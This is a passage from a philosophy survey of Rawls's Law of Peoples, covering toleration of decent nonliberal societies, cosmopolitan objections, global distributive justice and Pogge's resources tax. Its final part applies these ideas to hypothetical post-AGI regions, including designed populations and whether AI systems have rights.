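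The objection is strong when it concerns common institutions. If Leah's country must obey rules on trade or war, it should be able to vote on those rules and hear the reasons for them. In Rawls's account, peoples in good standing also owe one another public reasons for what they do. Tan accepts that liberal societies must be open to criticism too, and he thinks the United Nations should be able to discuss capital punishment in the United States. On this point, he and Rawls are closer than their disagreement over recognition suggests.

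Rawls has a harder time explaining why liberal peoples may not reserve some benefits for societies that share their principles. A union with common courts and shared citizenship might need equal rights in every member country to work. A bloc that merely lowered tariffs would not, and if it demanded them anyway, it would be using access to its market to press for reform. Rawls's argument counts against the tariff bloc's demand but gives little reason to condemn the union's, since equal standing among peoples need not entitle a people to join every association.

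Tan would accommodate decent peoples only as part of nonideal theory, because he thinks a fully just world would contain only liberal societies. Rawls did not make their equal standing provisional in this way. Maffettone argues in a book on international toleration that classifying states as liberal or nonliberal does not explain how they should relate to one another. This gives reason not to move straight from Tan's judgment to denying decent peoples standing. But it does not show that they should be fully recognized, which requires a separate argument about what peoples owe each other.

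### Duties to confront authoritarian states

Some recent work concerns when liberal states must oppose authoritarian ones, rather than when they may refuse to tolerate them. In *The duty to confront global authoritarianism* (2025), Pattison compares this duty with the duties to address climate change and pandemics. He thinks it can sometimes be weightier, because it concerns conditions that states need to fulfill their other duties. He also insists that liberal states avoid illiberal measures, which could further weaken the fight against authoritarianism.

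Leah's country is authoritarian on a broad definition, since its rulers do not face competitive elections. But Pattison's reason for the duty does not readily apply to it. A decent people follows the Law of Peoples, including its duty of assistance, so it has no policy of undermining the conditions for meeting global duties. The argument better fits the regimes in Pattison's *Confronting Global Authoritarian Partnerships*, which describes authoritarian actors working together across borders.

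Pattison's duty could still apply to a decent people because of its conduct. If Leah's government helped a neighbor's rulers suppress an election, liberal peoples would have a reason to confront it that had nothing to do with its rule on women. Rawls could agree, because such interference would violate another people's independence and liberties. The argument therefore gives liberal states a reason to resist such conduct, but not to deny a country equal standing just for being undemocratic at home.

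### The relativist complaint

Cosmopolitans think that Rawls asks too little of nonliberal societies, while relativists object that he imposes liberal terms even on those he tolerates. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, finds the relativist objection in the work of John Gray and Barry Hindess and thinks that Rawls did not fully answer it. Liberal peoples work out the Law of Peoples from their own idea of justice, and others can then join if they accept it. Audard also criticizes Rawls's hope that decent peoples will become liberal once liberals respect them. She writes that this hope reminds some critics of the colonial standard of civilization, even though it relies on persuasion rather than force.

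Rawls replied that the origin of the Law of Peoples does not matter so long as it requires of other societies only what they can reasonably accept without accepting an inferior status. A decent people need not give up its religious institutions, and it can hardly reject equality with other peoples as a Western idea. This reply works well for a people that already accepts the terms, but it is less persuasive to a government that wants equality with other governments while persecuting a religious minority at home. Rawls has to answer that the minority has a claim regardless of local tradition, which is how Tan defends Leah. So Rawls cannot object to Tan's universalism as such, only to the number of rights Tan would require.

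The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi worries that Rawls's theory turns those who think differently from adversaries into enemies of humanity. Tan answers that outlaw states refuse terms that liberal and nonliberal peoples both accept, and that no state today openly rejects human rights; even governments that violate them deny doing so. A relativist could reply that such denials may show only that admitting violations has bad consequences for a government. Tan also says that cosmopolitans appeal to reason, not fear, and must be ready to learn from those they criticize. This is a good answer for open debate, but not for trade disincentives, which affect a government's interests whether or not its members are convinced.

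Audard thinks that peoples can also make peace through negotiation, compromise and trust, without committing to shared principles of justice. Many cultures value bargaining highly, and she complains that Rawls overlooked this when he invented Kazanistan. Such a peace would require fewer changes in belief than Rawls's. But a persecuted minority would get only what the negotiators, including its own rulers, chose to secure for it.

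Rawls could meet part of Audard's complaint by giving up his prediction that respect leads to liberal reform. Liberal peoples would then recognize Leah's country for the institutions it has, without expecting those institutions to become more like their own. But they would have to accept that the rule against women in high office might still apply to Leah's granddaughters.

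## Whether toleration rules out global equality

Rawls's Law of Peoples allows a people to have equal standing and still be poor. If liberal peoples recognized Leah's country, where only men may hold the highest offices, it could make treaties with them as an equal even if its average income were a tenth of theirs. The Law of Peoples requires well-ordered peoples to assist societies that cannot yet sustain a decent government, but it sets no limit on inequality among those that can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators found it inconsistent to condemn such inequality within a society but not between societies. One possible explanation for the difference is that a principle of equality would be too liberal for decent peoples to accept, in which case toleration would leave people in poor countries worse off.

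### The duty of assistance

Rawls called a society burdened if it is not aggressive but lacks the political traditions, skills or resources it needs to become well-ordered. Under his duty of assistance, other peoples must help such a society become able to manage its own affairs under a liberal or decent government. Once it can, the duty ends, even if the society is still relatively poor.

Rawls compared the duty of assistance to his principle of just savings, under which each generation must save for later ones until just institutions are secure and may then stop adding to the society's capital. He thought that such institutions do not require great wealth, and that how much they require depends on the society's history and its conception of justice.

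Suppose a society needs an average income of about 3,000 to pay for courts, schools and a basic safety net. Well-ordered peoples must help a country that has only 2,000, but under this duty of assistance a country with 40,000 owes nothing to a well-ordered country with 4,000. A principle that limited inequality would also apply to the gap between those two countries, and it might require yearly payments for as long as the gap remained too wide.

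Rawls thought that money was often essential but never enough, because a society's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. He cited the economist Amartya Sen's study of famines in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. Sen found that the drops in food production would not have caused famine under a government that cared for all its people and had a reasonable system of public support. Rawls also pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where women gained wider access to politics, education and property in the late 1970s. Births per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 in Kerala, and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China, which imposed harsh restrictions on family size. Well-ordered peoples may therefore help more by giving advice and insisting on human rights than by sending money.

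The commentary *The Law of Nations* treats assistance as a demanding duty of justice that may require long-term support for education, agriculture and infrastructure. Rawls compares this duty with savings, and the commentary infers that a people should meet it before working out what the difference principle requires at home.

Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, regards Rawls's duty of assistance as one of humanity, because it presupposes that the rich countries own what they give. Justice requires first settling what belongs to whom. If part of the income from an oil field rightly belongs to a poor country, handing it over is like paying a debt, and the payer has no general right to attach conditions. Rawls's duty can be strict without settling this question of ownership.

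Pogge (2004) doubts that Rawls's parties would adopt the duty of assistance. The parties represent only liberal and decent peoples, who have reason to help one another in times of need, but burdened societies have no representative. Rawls suggested that peoples may at first want every society to be well-ordered out of self-interest, because such societies are peaceful, and may later come to care about one another. But self-interest is a weak motive for helping burdened societies, since they are not aggressive.

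Rawls gave three reasons to reduce inequality within a society: the poor suffer hardship, others may treat them as inferiors, and wealth can make politics unfair. Between peoples, he expected the duty of assistance to deal with hardship. He thought citizens of a well-ordered people have no good reason to feel inferior to richer foreigners, since their own people can save more or borrow if it wants to be richer. He relied on peoples' equal representation in the second original position and on standards for trade to keep relations between them fair. Peoples would have to correct any "unjustified distributive effects" of their common organizations.

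### Two countries that start equal

Rawls conceded that a global principle of distribution is appealing in the present world, with its extreme injustice and poverty. He objected to a principle that would still apply once every society was well-ordered, and he gave two cases in which he thought its results were unacceptable.

In one case, two liberal or decent countries have the same population and the same wealth. One decides to save more and industrialize, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the industrial country is twice as wealthy. Suppose that average income starts at 10,000 in both countries, then grows by 2 percent a year in the industrial country and not at all in the pastoral one. After 35 years, the industrial country's average is about 20,000. A tax of one-tenth of the gap would cost each person there 1,000 that year, and some payment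 would be due every year until the gap closed.

In Rawls's other case, two countries both secure the elements of equal justice for women. In the first, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the second, women freely hold religious and social values that favor large families. Suppose each country starts with 5 million people and a total income of 50 billion, and total income doubles in both over 35 years. If the first population stays at 5 million while the second doubles, average incomes are again 20,000 in the first country and 10,000 in the second.

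In both cases, Rawls thought it wrong to tax the richer country to benefit the poorer one. The intuition is that people who gave something up to become richer should not have to share the results with people who freely chose otherwise. The pastoral country has already had 35 years of leisure. If it also received part of the industrial country's income, it would benefit from savings it chose not to make.

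The intuition depends on the two countries starting out equal. Suppose instead that the poorer country began with an average income of 5,000 because a neighbor had seized its mines, but then saved as diligently as the industrial country and also grew by 2 percent a year. After 35 years it would have 10,000 and the industrial country 20,000, just as in Rawls's case, but their choices would not explain the gap. The duty of assistance would still require no transfer if both countries were well-ordered.

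The cases also leave out the people born after the decision. When a population doubles in 35 years, at least half of its members were not alive at the start. Tan quotes Beitz's comparison with children whose parents chose badly. We do not hold the children responsible for their condition, and the parents' fault does not make the children's well-being matter less.

Rawls allowed that an egalitarian principle could have a target and a cutoff point, and he thought such a principle might be much the same in practice as the duty of assistance. His two cases therefore count only against principles that continue to apply among well-ordered peoples.

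### Natural resources and trade

Beitz (1979) had defended principles of this kind twenty years earlier in *Political Theory and International Relations*. He first imagines a world in which countries do not trade. Their representatives do not know what resources their own territories hold, but they know that some territories are rich in resources and others poor. He argues that they would adopt a resource redistribution principle, to give every society a fair chance to establish just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. Each person would start with an equal claim to a share of the world's resources, and some could have larger shares only if this benefited those with the least.

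Beitz's argument resembles Rawls's claim that nobody deserves to be born talented, but Beitz thinks this reasoning is stronger when applied to resources. A pianist's talent is part of who she is, so she may not need to justify having it. Resources such as diamonds are not part of anyone, so people have to appropriate them, and when resources are scarce, those who end up with too little can ask for a justification.

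Rawls replied that a country's political culture matters far more than its resources, citing Japan, which has done well with few, and Argentina, which has had serious difficulties with many. He conjectured that almost every society has enough resources to become well-ordered if it governs itself sensibly. If he is right, societies can reach the target of assistance without Beitz's principle. But a people that strikes oil may still receive a fortune it did nothing to earn, and other countries' success through good political culture does not show that this people is entitled to keep all of it.

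Beitz's argument about trade goes further. He held that justice applies wherever institutions produce benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist, even if some participants are unwilling. Slaves in ancient Greece, for example, had claims of justice against the cities that held them. International trade and investment also produce such benefits and burdens. A country that sells a few products to a few buyers may find it very costly to stop, which gives its trading partners power over it. Beitz admitted that researchers disagreed about who gains most from trade, and that domestic politics might explain some of the differences in gains, but he still thought that economic interdependence supported a global version of the difference principle.

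*The Law of Nations* raises a practical objection to a global difference principle. The principle guides the design of property, contract and tax law, so applying it requires a legislature and courts, and the world has no common government to provide them. National governments cannot each apply it to the whole world either, because none of them controls the laws under which most of the world's poorest people live. This objection is serious, but it does not rule out a tax that national governments could collect themselves.

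### Pogge's resources tax

Pogge proposed such a tax in 1994, in reply to Rawls's 1993 lecture. For the sake of argument, he accepted that the parties represent peoples, that every person belongs to exactly one people with its own territory, and that past crimes play no part in the case for equality. He wanted to show that Rawls's parties would still choose a more egalitarian Law of Peoples.

Under Pogge's global resources tax, each people would own and control the resources in its territory but would pay a tax on whatever it extracted, so oil left in the ground would not be taxed. Governments could extend the tax to pollution and to some uses of land. Pogge compared humanity's claim on these resources to preferred stock, which gives its holder a share of the profits but no control over the company.

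He used Saudi Arabia and Japan to explain who would bear the cost. Suppose, with invented quantities, that an oil exporter extracts 1 billion barrels a year, uses 100 million and sells 900 million to an importer that has no oil. At a tax of $2 a barrel, the exporter's government owes $2 billion. If the tax raises the price from $18 to $19.50 a barrel, the importer pays an extra $1.35 billion and the exporter bears the other $650 million. The importer bears about two-thirds of the cost even though it owes no tax on extraction. The burden thus depends on how much of a resource people consume as well as how much they have.

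Pogge suggested raising up to 1 percent of world product, or about $270 billion a year at the time. This would have been $270 a year for each of the world's poorest billion people if all of it had reached them. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of the total and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel.

Ideally, the money would go to the governments of the poorest societies as a matter of right. In practice, a corrupt government could lose its payments, and United Nations agencies or private organizations might then spend the money on the country's poorer citizens. If a country refused to pay the tax, other countries would collect what it owed through duties on its trade, so the system would not need a world government.

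Pogge has two arguments that Rawls's parties would accept the tax. One assumes that each people cares at least slightly about its standard of living. Suppose a representative thinks her people is equally likely to have an average income of 1,000 or 30,000, and that the tax would add 200 in the poor case and cost 300 in the rich one. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, but gaining a fifth of a small income matters more than losing a hundredth of a large one. To avoid this result, Rawls has to assume that peoples have no interest in income beyond what just institutions require.

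Pogge's other argument grants that assumption. The parties would then care about the tax only if inequality affected their domestic institutions, and he thinks it does. Firms and governments from rich countries can bribe a poor country's officials or help a favored faction win power. A representative therefore has a reason to prefer smaller gaps in wealth even if she cares only about keeping her society just.

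This argument is harder for Rawls to resist because it relies on an interest he himself attributes to peoples. But it supports limiting inequality only to the extent that inequality threatens institutions, and strict laws against foreign bribery might remove part of that threat. Pogge thought it unrealistic to expect such corruption to end while inequality remained so great.

The resources tax also largely avoids the objection in Rawls's two cases. The industrial country would pay for the oil and other resources it used, not for having saved, and the pastoral country would receive nothing if other countries were much poorer.

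### Whether decent peoples explain the omission

In his 1993 lecture, Rawls linked distributive justice to toleration. He argued, in a passage Tan quotes, that because hierarchical societies reject all liberal principles of domestic justice, we cannot suppose they would accept such principles in dealing with other peoples. Pogge wrote in 2001 that the need to accommodate decent societies was Rawls's most promising explanation for treating the international case differently from the domestic one.

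Tan replies that a society can reject some liberal principles and accept others. Leah's country could support an international tax and receive money from it without opening any office to women. Its government would have to accept a principle of equality between peoples, but it already relies on one when it asks for equal standing. Rawls himself defended such a government's right to ask for equality abroad without practicing it at home. Stoian reports that Buchanan, too, thinks even inegalitarian societies would support a limit on economic inequality between peoples.

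Pogge recalls the debates of the 1970s about a new international economic order and expects most of the world to welcome his proposed tax. He writes that its chief opponents are affluent liberal societies, and he calls it perverse for them to refuse a more equal order on the ground that poorer societies do not value equality as they do.

Some decent peoples might still oppose the tax because they own a lot of oil. Oman and Qatar, which Förster judged to be among the closest real examples of decent societies, both export oil and gas. But a representative in the second original position does not know what resources her people has, so she cannot object for that reason.

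Toleration does conflict with equality among all the world's individuals. A transfer to Leah's government might never reach Leah, so Tan argues that cosmopolitan justice also requires a fairer distribution within hierarchical societies. He accepts this consequence because he does not think that liberals should tolerate nonliberal political orders as a matter of principle. Someone who agrees with Rawls about toleration cannot accept Tan's position but can still support equality between peoples.

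Pogge's tax lies between the two. Its rules would give governments an incentive to improve the lives of the poorest people in their societies but would not require equal incomes or equal citizenship. A decent people could hardly object to that incentive, because its own idea of the common good includes everyone's fundamental interests.

Pogge objects that Rawls's international parties choose fixed rules rather than a standard for judging institutions, and this objection also applies to distribution. Citizens can use the difference principle to change economic rules within their society that harm the poorest. On Pogge's reading, peoples have no such standard for the rules between them, which come largely from treaties in which the richer side usually has more bargaining power.

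To illustrate, he imagines a world in which 15 percent of people live in countries with an average income of $30,000 and the rest live in countries with an average of $1,200. Every society is well-ordered, and the rich countries fulfill the duty of assistance. They also control about 82 percent of the world's income, so they can press for favorable terms on trade, loans and patents. Those terms help them grow faster, which increases their advantage in the next negotiation. Rawls had warned of the same process within a society, where many individually fair agreements can gradually make conditions too unequal for later ones to be fair.

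Rawls can point to his standards of fair trade and his provision for correcting unjustified effects. Pogge answers that Rawls supplied no principle for deciding which effects are unjustified. The need to accommodate decent peoples does not explain this gap, because they are as likely as liberal peoples to be disadvantaged by a treaty. Buchanan suggests instead that Rawls failed to take account of the global basic structure.

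### Who answers for a people's choices

A better defense of Rawls appeals to responsibility. Tan quotes the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that respecting a nation's self-determination includes treating it as responsible for its decisions about resources, growth and the environment. If other peoples compensated a people for every loss, it would have less reason to choose carefully. If they then wanted a say in its choices, it could fairly complain.

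*The Law of Nations* also compares societies to families. Parents should not give one child less care because she is less talented than her brother, but they do not owe the same care to a child from another family. Similarly, Rawls can hold both that birth should not determine a person's share within a society and that its members have claims that outsiders lack.

Tan objects that this defense treats a whole people as if it were one person making a choice. Rawls's domestic theory limits how far a person's prospects may suffer from decisions she did not make, and Tan finds no similar limit in the international theory.

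Pogge accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the results of its decisions than others do, but he denies that it must bear all of them. Under Rawls's domestic theory, children whose parents saved nothing may end up poorer than their neighbors, but they still have equal liberties and fair opportunities. Pogge also points out that the harm a bad decision does depends on the surrounding rules. If a father takes out an unwise loan, his children can lose their freedom where the law allows debt bondage, but otherwise the family loses only money. The rules of world trade similarly help determine how much a country's mistakes harm it.

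Rawls's defenders can reply that later generations also inherit the benefits of earlier choices and may choose differently themselves. Someone born in the pastoral country grows up with its leisure and can vote to industrialize. This reply is reasonable for a democracy that can afford to change course, but less convincing for Leah's country. Suppose its rulers spend thirty years of oil income on a grand new capital. The women's council objects, and the rulers listen, give their reasons and build it anyway. Leah's daughter later earns half of what she could have earned across the border. If foreigners refuse to help because her people chose this, they leave her poorer because of a decision that her mother opposed and had no vote on.

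The appeal to responsibility is therefore weaker for decent peoples than for liberal ones. It is strongest when applied to two democracies whose citizens have long made their own choices, where the need to tolerate nonliberal societies does not arise.

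## Peoples, decency and basic rights in a future divided after AGI

Rawls wrote about existing countries, on a planet where nearly all the land already belonged to someone. Some recent writers ask how societies with different values might share a much larger world. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. AGI might speed up research and industry so much that people could settle other planets and eventually other star systems. Groups that disagree about how to live might then each govern a large share of the resources, on Earth or in space. This section uses "region" to mean a self-governing part of such a divided civilization with its own dominant values.

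In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. *Stratified Utopia* extends the idea to a series of shells around Earth, with ordinary human life at the center and stranger values farther out, but gives this outcome only about a 5 percent chance. Still, almost any lasting division would raise Rawls's question of what one society must accept in another.

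### Three proposals and their common rules

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib think markets and democracy should govern even a civilization spread across many planets. They imagine a loose federation with many levels, in which the widest levels have the fewest rules. Two neighboring planets might share courts and taxes, while planets a thousand light-years apart might agree on little more than how to keep the peace. Some planets would be fairly isolated and largely govern themselves.

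Goldstein and Salib rely on familiar arguments for democracy, including one from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. People who disagree about values can compromise by voting and bargaining, while rights protect those who lose. They expect such compromise to matter more in the far future, when enhanced humans and many kinds of AI may disagree more widely than people do now. They do not discuss how illiberal an isolated planet could become before the rest of the federation had grounds to object. The federation's thin central rules seem to leave room for a decent nonliberal planet, but Goldstein and Salib's commitment to democracy seems to count against allowing one.

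In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful before she knows what she wants to do with her life. He also extends Rawls's idea of all-purpose primary goods from persons to whole societies. These societal goods include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. Common rules would protect these goods, keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill had described viatopia as plausibly a society in which many moral points of view can flourish.

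Goldstein and Salib object that viatopia sounds liberal but might not be. MacAskill's formal definition requires an expected value of at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 percent chance of reaching 50 percent and otherwise achieve nothing, while liberal institutions were certain to reach 45 percent. The seizure is worth only 10 percent on average, but only it offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which course MacAskill's view recommends. He would presumably reject the seizure. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he strongly favors distributing power. But he treats who should hold it, whether humans, AIs or future generations, as an open question about viatopia.

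The remaining proposal revives an idea from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought people were too different for any single kind of community to be best for everyone. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he therefore favored a framework in which people can try out many utopias, alone or together. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies this framework to the world after AGI. Communities would be sovereign and would not interfere with one another, as long as each met minimum liberal standards, the most important being freedom of exit and entry. Dissatisfied groups would also have a right to found new communities. If a regime trapped its members, other communities could use targeted, nonviolent measures to dismantle it.

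*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals, points out a problem with relying on people's freedom to leave their communities. Someone must be able to stop a powerful community from closing its borders, and nobody can escape that enforcer's authority. People also disagree about when an enforcer is protecting members from domination and when it is imposing its own values on their community. Rawls and his critics disagreed about decent societies in much the same way.

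The proposals also differ in their reasons for accepting diversity. According to the survey, liberal pluralists may value liberty permanently, whereas viatopia keeps options open because nobody yet knows what the best future is. If people in a viatopia became confident that they knew, they would lose that reason for tolerating other views. Rawls's toleration does not depend on such ignorance, since he was already confident that liberal democracy was superior.

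### Gabriel's proposal for a global consensus

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, made an early attempt to connect AI with Rawls's international theory in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asks which values powerful AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it into AI would impose it on people who don't accept it. He therefore looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons.

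AI could follow the principles of justice of whichever society uses it, as long as those principles have the right kind of support there. Gabriel cites *The Law of Peoples* for the idea that nonliberal societies may have their own consensus on justice. But he thinks this option has limits. Some widely supported local practices are oppressive, and societies with defensible principles may still come into conflict. AI may also be a global technology that is hard to divide, as the internet has been. He suggests that AI might instead follow human rights, on which there may be a global overlapping consensus.

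Gabriel raises doubts about this suggestion. Rights against violence have wide support but give AI little guidance about what to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so they do not translate directly into instructions for a machine. A survey of 84 AI ethics documents found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but the interpretations of these principles differed. Few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

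In a divided future, one of his reasons for global principles would be weaker, because regions separated by light-years could run separate AI systems, each following local principles. The danger of oppressive local principles would remain, and might grow if a region's AI systems enforced them without outsiders noticing.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says he wants AI systems to have broadly prosocial drives but not to promote a particular moral view, which would partly address Gabriel's worry about imposing values. Ramsahoye suggests that AI representatives could speak for different cultures in a "moral parliament" and help them find common ground. That might produce the intercultural agreement that Gabriel found missing, though whoever designed the representatives would have considerable influence over it. Other writers have recently asked whether some future AI systems might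 have rights themselves.

### Whether a region would be a people

No published work appears to apply *The Law of Peoples* itself to this kind of future, so the application below is original and critics have not yet responded to it.

Imagine a region called Ardena, around a distant star. A mining company reached it first with AI-run ships, then brought in ten million settlers from dozens of countries. The company's board became the government. The official doctrine in its charter is that people live best in small communities that make things by hand, and only those who profess this doctrine may hold high office. Government-owned AI systems do nearly all the heavy work and provide everyone with food, housing and medical care. Every settlement and every minority religion has a council, which the board must hear and answer before it decides. Ardena has never threatened anyone.

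Rawls treats only peoples as equals, so Ardena must first qualify as a people. When they arrive, the settlers share an employer but little history, and they may feel closer to their old countries than to one another. But common sympathies can develop, and a century of building a society around another star could provide the shared political past that Mill thought most important. The company's role in founding Ardena would not prevent this.

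The board's loyalties are a greater obstacle. A people's government protects its members' fundamental interests, whereas a company's board works for its owners. If those owners live on Earth and can order the board to cut medical care to pay larger dividends, Ardena is a business with residents, not a people. It becomes a candidate for peoplehood only when the board answers to a common good that includes every resident. Rawls's argument that a territory needs a responsible agent does not help Ardena's case, because a company can look after land well and still neglect its residents.

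Goldstein and Salib doubt that the first owners of resources in space would control them forever. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet their companies do not dominate those markets today. Trade moves resources to those who can use them best, and democracies can break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But Ardena's company is also its government, so no democracy has the authority to break it up.

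A region could also begin under one ruler. In *Dark Skies* (2020), as summarized in *From territorial scale to distributed agency*, Deudney warns that power is likely to become extremely concentrated in isolated colonies with few resources. MacAskill says in *How to make the future better* that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labor for their economies or armies. In the interview, he doubts that a supreme ruler would have the right values even after reflecting on them, since people tend to improve their views through contact with equals who challenge them.

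Rule by one person would not by itself disqualify a region under Rawls's theory, because his consultation hierarchy leaves the final decision to the rulers. But new technology might let a ruler live for centuries, which would make it hard to tell whether members' rights depended on the region's institutions or on her character. If a ruler has an ordinary lifespan, outsiders can see what happens when power passes to someone new. Goldstein and Salib also point out that long-lived dictators could entrench bad policies for much longer than past rulers.

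AI systems might found a region by themselves, but they could meet Rawls's description of a people only if they had a moral nature and would keep to fair terms. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a sense of justice does not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They do not think that current AI systems have this sense of justice or that it will simply emerge in later ones, but engineers might deliberately build it. Common sympathies raise a further problem. A million copies of one system would cooperate easily, but if they never had anything to argue about, they might resemble one agent with many bodies more than a society. Pettit's account of a people, which depends on members debating what their government should do, would probably exclude them.

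### Ardena and the criteria of decency

Suppose Ardena's company no longer has outside owners and Ardena's residents have come to feel they belong together. To be decent, Ardena must also have no aggressive aims, secure human rights, follow an idea of the common good and consult its members.

Ardena's conduct abroad seems blameless, since it has attacked no one and keeps its agreements. But suppose its ships claim 900 of the 1,000 unclaimed star systems nearby before any other region can arrive, without conquering anyone. MacAskill worries that space might be allocated by the rule of "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib are less troubled because they think clear, medium-sized holdings tend to work best economically, even when they initially go to whoever arrives first.

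Rawls's principles hardly address unclaimed territory, because he began with peoples who already had land. His idea of a satisfied people is more useful, since Ardena looks unsatisfied if it claims 900 star systems it has no use for, regardless of its charter. If it claimed only two and left the rest for later settlers, that doubt would mostly disappear. Under Beitz's argument about natural resources, Ardena would also have to justify its share to those who ended up with too little.

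Ardena does well on most of the human rights Rawls lists. Everyone has the means to live, and residents own their homes and tools. Members of minority religions may worship freely. The charter bars them from high office unless they also profess the charter's doctrine, but Kazanistan, which Rawls called decent, has a similar rule. Anyone who thinks Kazanistan's rule violates human rights should object to Ardena's too.

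Rawls's requirement that a decent society help its members emigrate is harder to meet. If the nearest other region is fifty light-years away, the journey takes at least fifty years as measured in either region. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that travelers might find their destination unrecognizable. Ardena could offer a ship and still give a dissenter little real choice. Ramsahoye's framework would at least guarantee her a right to enter another community, which Rawls did not.

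In *Stratified Utopia*, firewalls would keep people in the inner shells from learning that the outer ones exist. This would protect traditional ways of life, but it would also deny people the knowledge they need to decide whether to leave. *Stratified Utopia* concedes that this seems unjust and suggests moving people outward when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection, but that is too late for someone who wants to leave while still alive. A region that hid the alternatives from its members would fail Rawls's requirement even if it never physically stopped them from leaving.

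The board's councils look like a consultation hierarchy, but the board has little practical need to listen to them. In most countries, a government that ignores everyone eventually has trouble collecting taxes or finding soldiers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that such states would still depend on their citizens if citizens owned the AI systems and paid the taxes on their profits. They contrast this with the Gulf oil states, which own the oil and need only a few people to extract and sell it.

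Ardena is like the Gulf states in this respect because its government owns the machines, so Goldstein and Salib's reply gives its residents no protection. Ardena could still be decent, since two of the closest real examples Förster found, Oman and Qatar, are oil exporters. But consultation in Ardena would depend almost entirely on the good faith of officials, and residents could do little if it ran out. Spreading ownership of the AI systems among the settlements would give the councils bargaining power without requiring Ardena to become a democracy.

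### A population designed to agree

Ramsahoye warns that states might use AI to manufacture members whose values are "aligned by construction", so that they never want to leave. Suppose Ardena later begins to design its new members this way. After two generations, the councils that once raised 1,000 objections a year raise five, and the board hears and carefully answers each one.

Ardena still follows the letter of Rawls's guidelines, since it consults every group and takes any dissent seriously. But rulers are supposed to learn from consultation when a law fails to serve someone's interests. If the designers have removed the ability to notice such a failure, a lack of dissent is no longer evidence that the law is working. The board's belief that it serves everyone also becomes less reasonable, because that belief relies on agreement the board produced.

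A defender of Ardena could reply that every society shapes its children's values, and that decent societies openly teach a religion or doctrine. The difference is partly one of degree, but ordinary upbringing often fails to produce agreement. Leah, for example, came to reject her own country's ban on women in high office. With perfect design, nobody like Leah would be born. Her country's women's council can win reforms only because some women disagree with the men who govern them.

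Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar danger for democracy. People could make AI voters cheaply and tune their opinions, so whoever could buy the most computing power might win every election. Goldstein and Salib consider denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, and limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They also suggest requiring that new AIs' political views vary somewhat at random.

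Consultation is less vulnerable to numbers, because even a small group has a right to an answer. But Rawls requires only that a group's representative body include some of its own members, who share its fundamental interests. Even with a limit on the number of new members, Ardena's board could fill a religious minority's council with designed members who sincerely practiced the religion and approved of their own exclusion from office.

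Random variation would be a better safeguard. Suppose Ardena leaves 10,000 of its new members undesigned, and 40 percent of them object to the rule on high office, compared with 0.1 percent of the others. The board would then know that design explains most of the agreement. If hardly any of the undesigned members objected, the agreement would be better evidence that the rule suits the people who live under it, provided they could speak freely.

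The Law of Peoples contains no rule against designing people to agree, and outsiders who demanded one would be interfering in how a region raises its children. Henry Shue thought human rights protect people against standard threats, and Gabriel notes that new technology may create new ones, which could justify the demand. A right not to be made incapable of objecting could extend the liberty of conscience already on Rawls's list, since that liberty is of little use when the state has designed a person's conscience to approve of the state. Other peoples could insist on this right for the region's future members while respecting its existing members, who did nothing wrong and may love their home.

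### Whether the rights list covers digital minds

Ardena also owns two billion AI systems. Whether this makes it a slave society depends on whom human rights protect. Rawls's list bans slavery, but he wrote it for human beings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the political conception of the person in his domestic theory does not exclude AI. It requires a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, and they think an AI system could have both without being sentient. Such a system would be a person with claims of its own, although they deny that we would owe it the same treatment as a human, since AI systems differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time and in why they would cooperate. If Ardena's systems were persons in this sense, owning them would look like slavery, and officials could not reasonably believe that the law served everyone. But Rawls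 used this conception for citizens of a liberal democracy and did not expect decent peoples to accept it, so they might reject its extension to AI as a liberal doctrine. Many other philosophers hold that moral status depends on sentience. On their view, Ardena might wrong a system that could suffer even if it was not a person, much as people can wrong animals, which Rawls's list does not protect either. MacAskill warns in *Better Futures* that people might, for their own benefit, create digital servants with bad lives, and Goldstein and Salib leave open whether AIs have a well-being that matters morally. Other peoples could therefore agree on every other fact about Ardena and still disagree about whether it was a decent society or a slave society.

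## Whether toleration between such regions would hold

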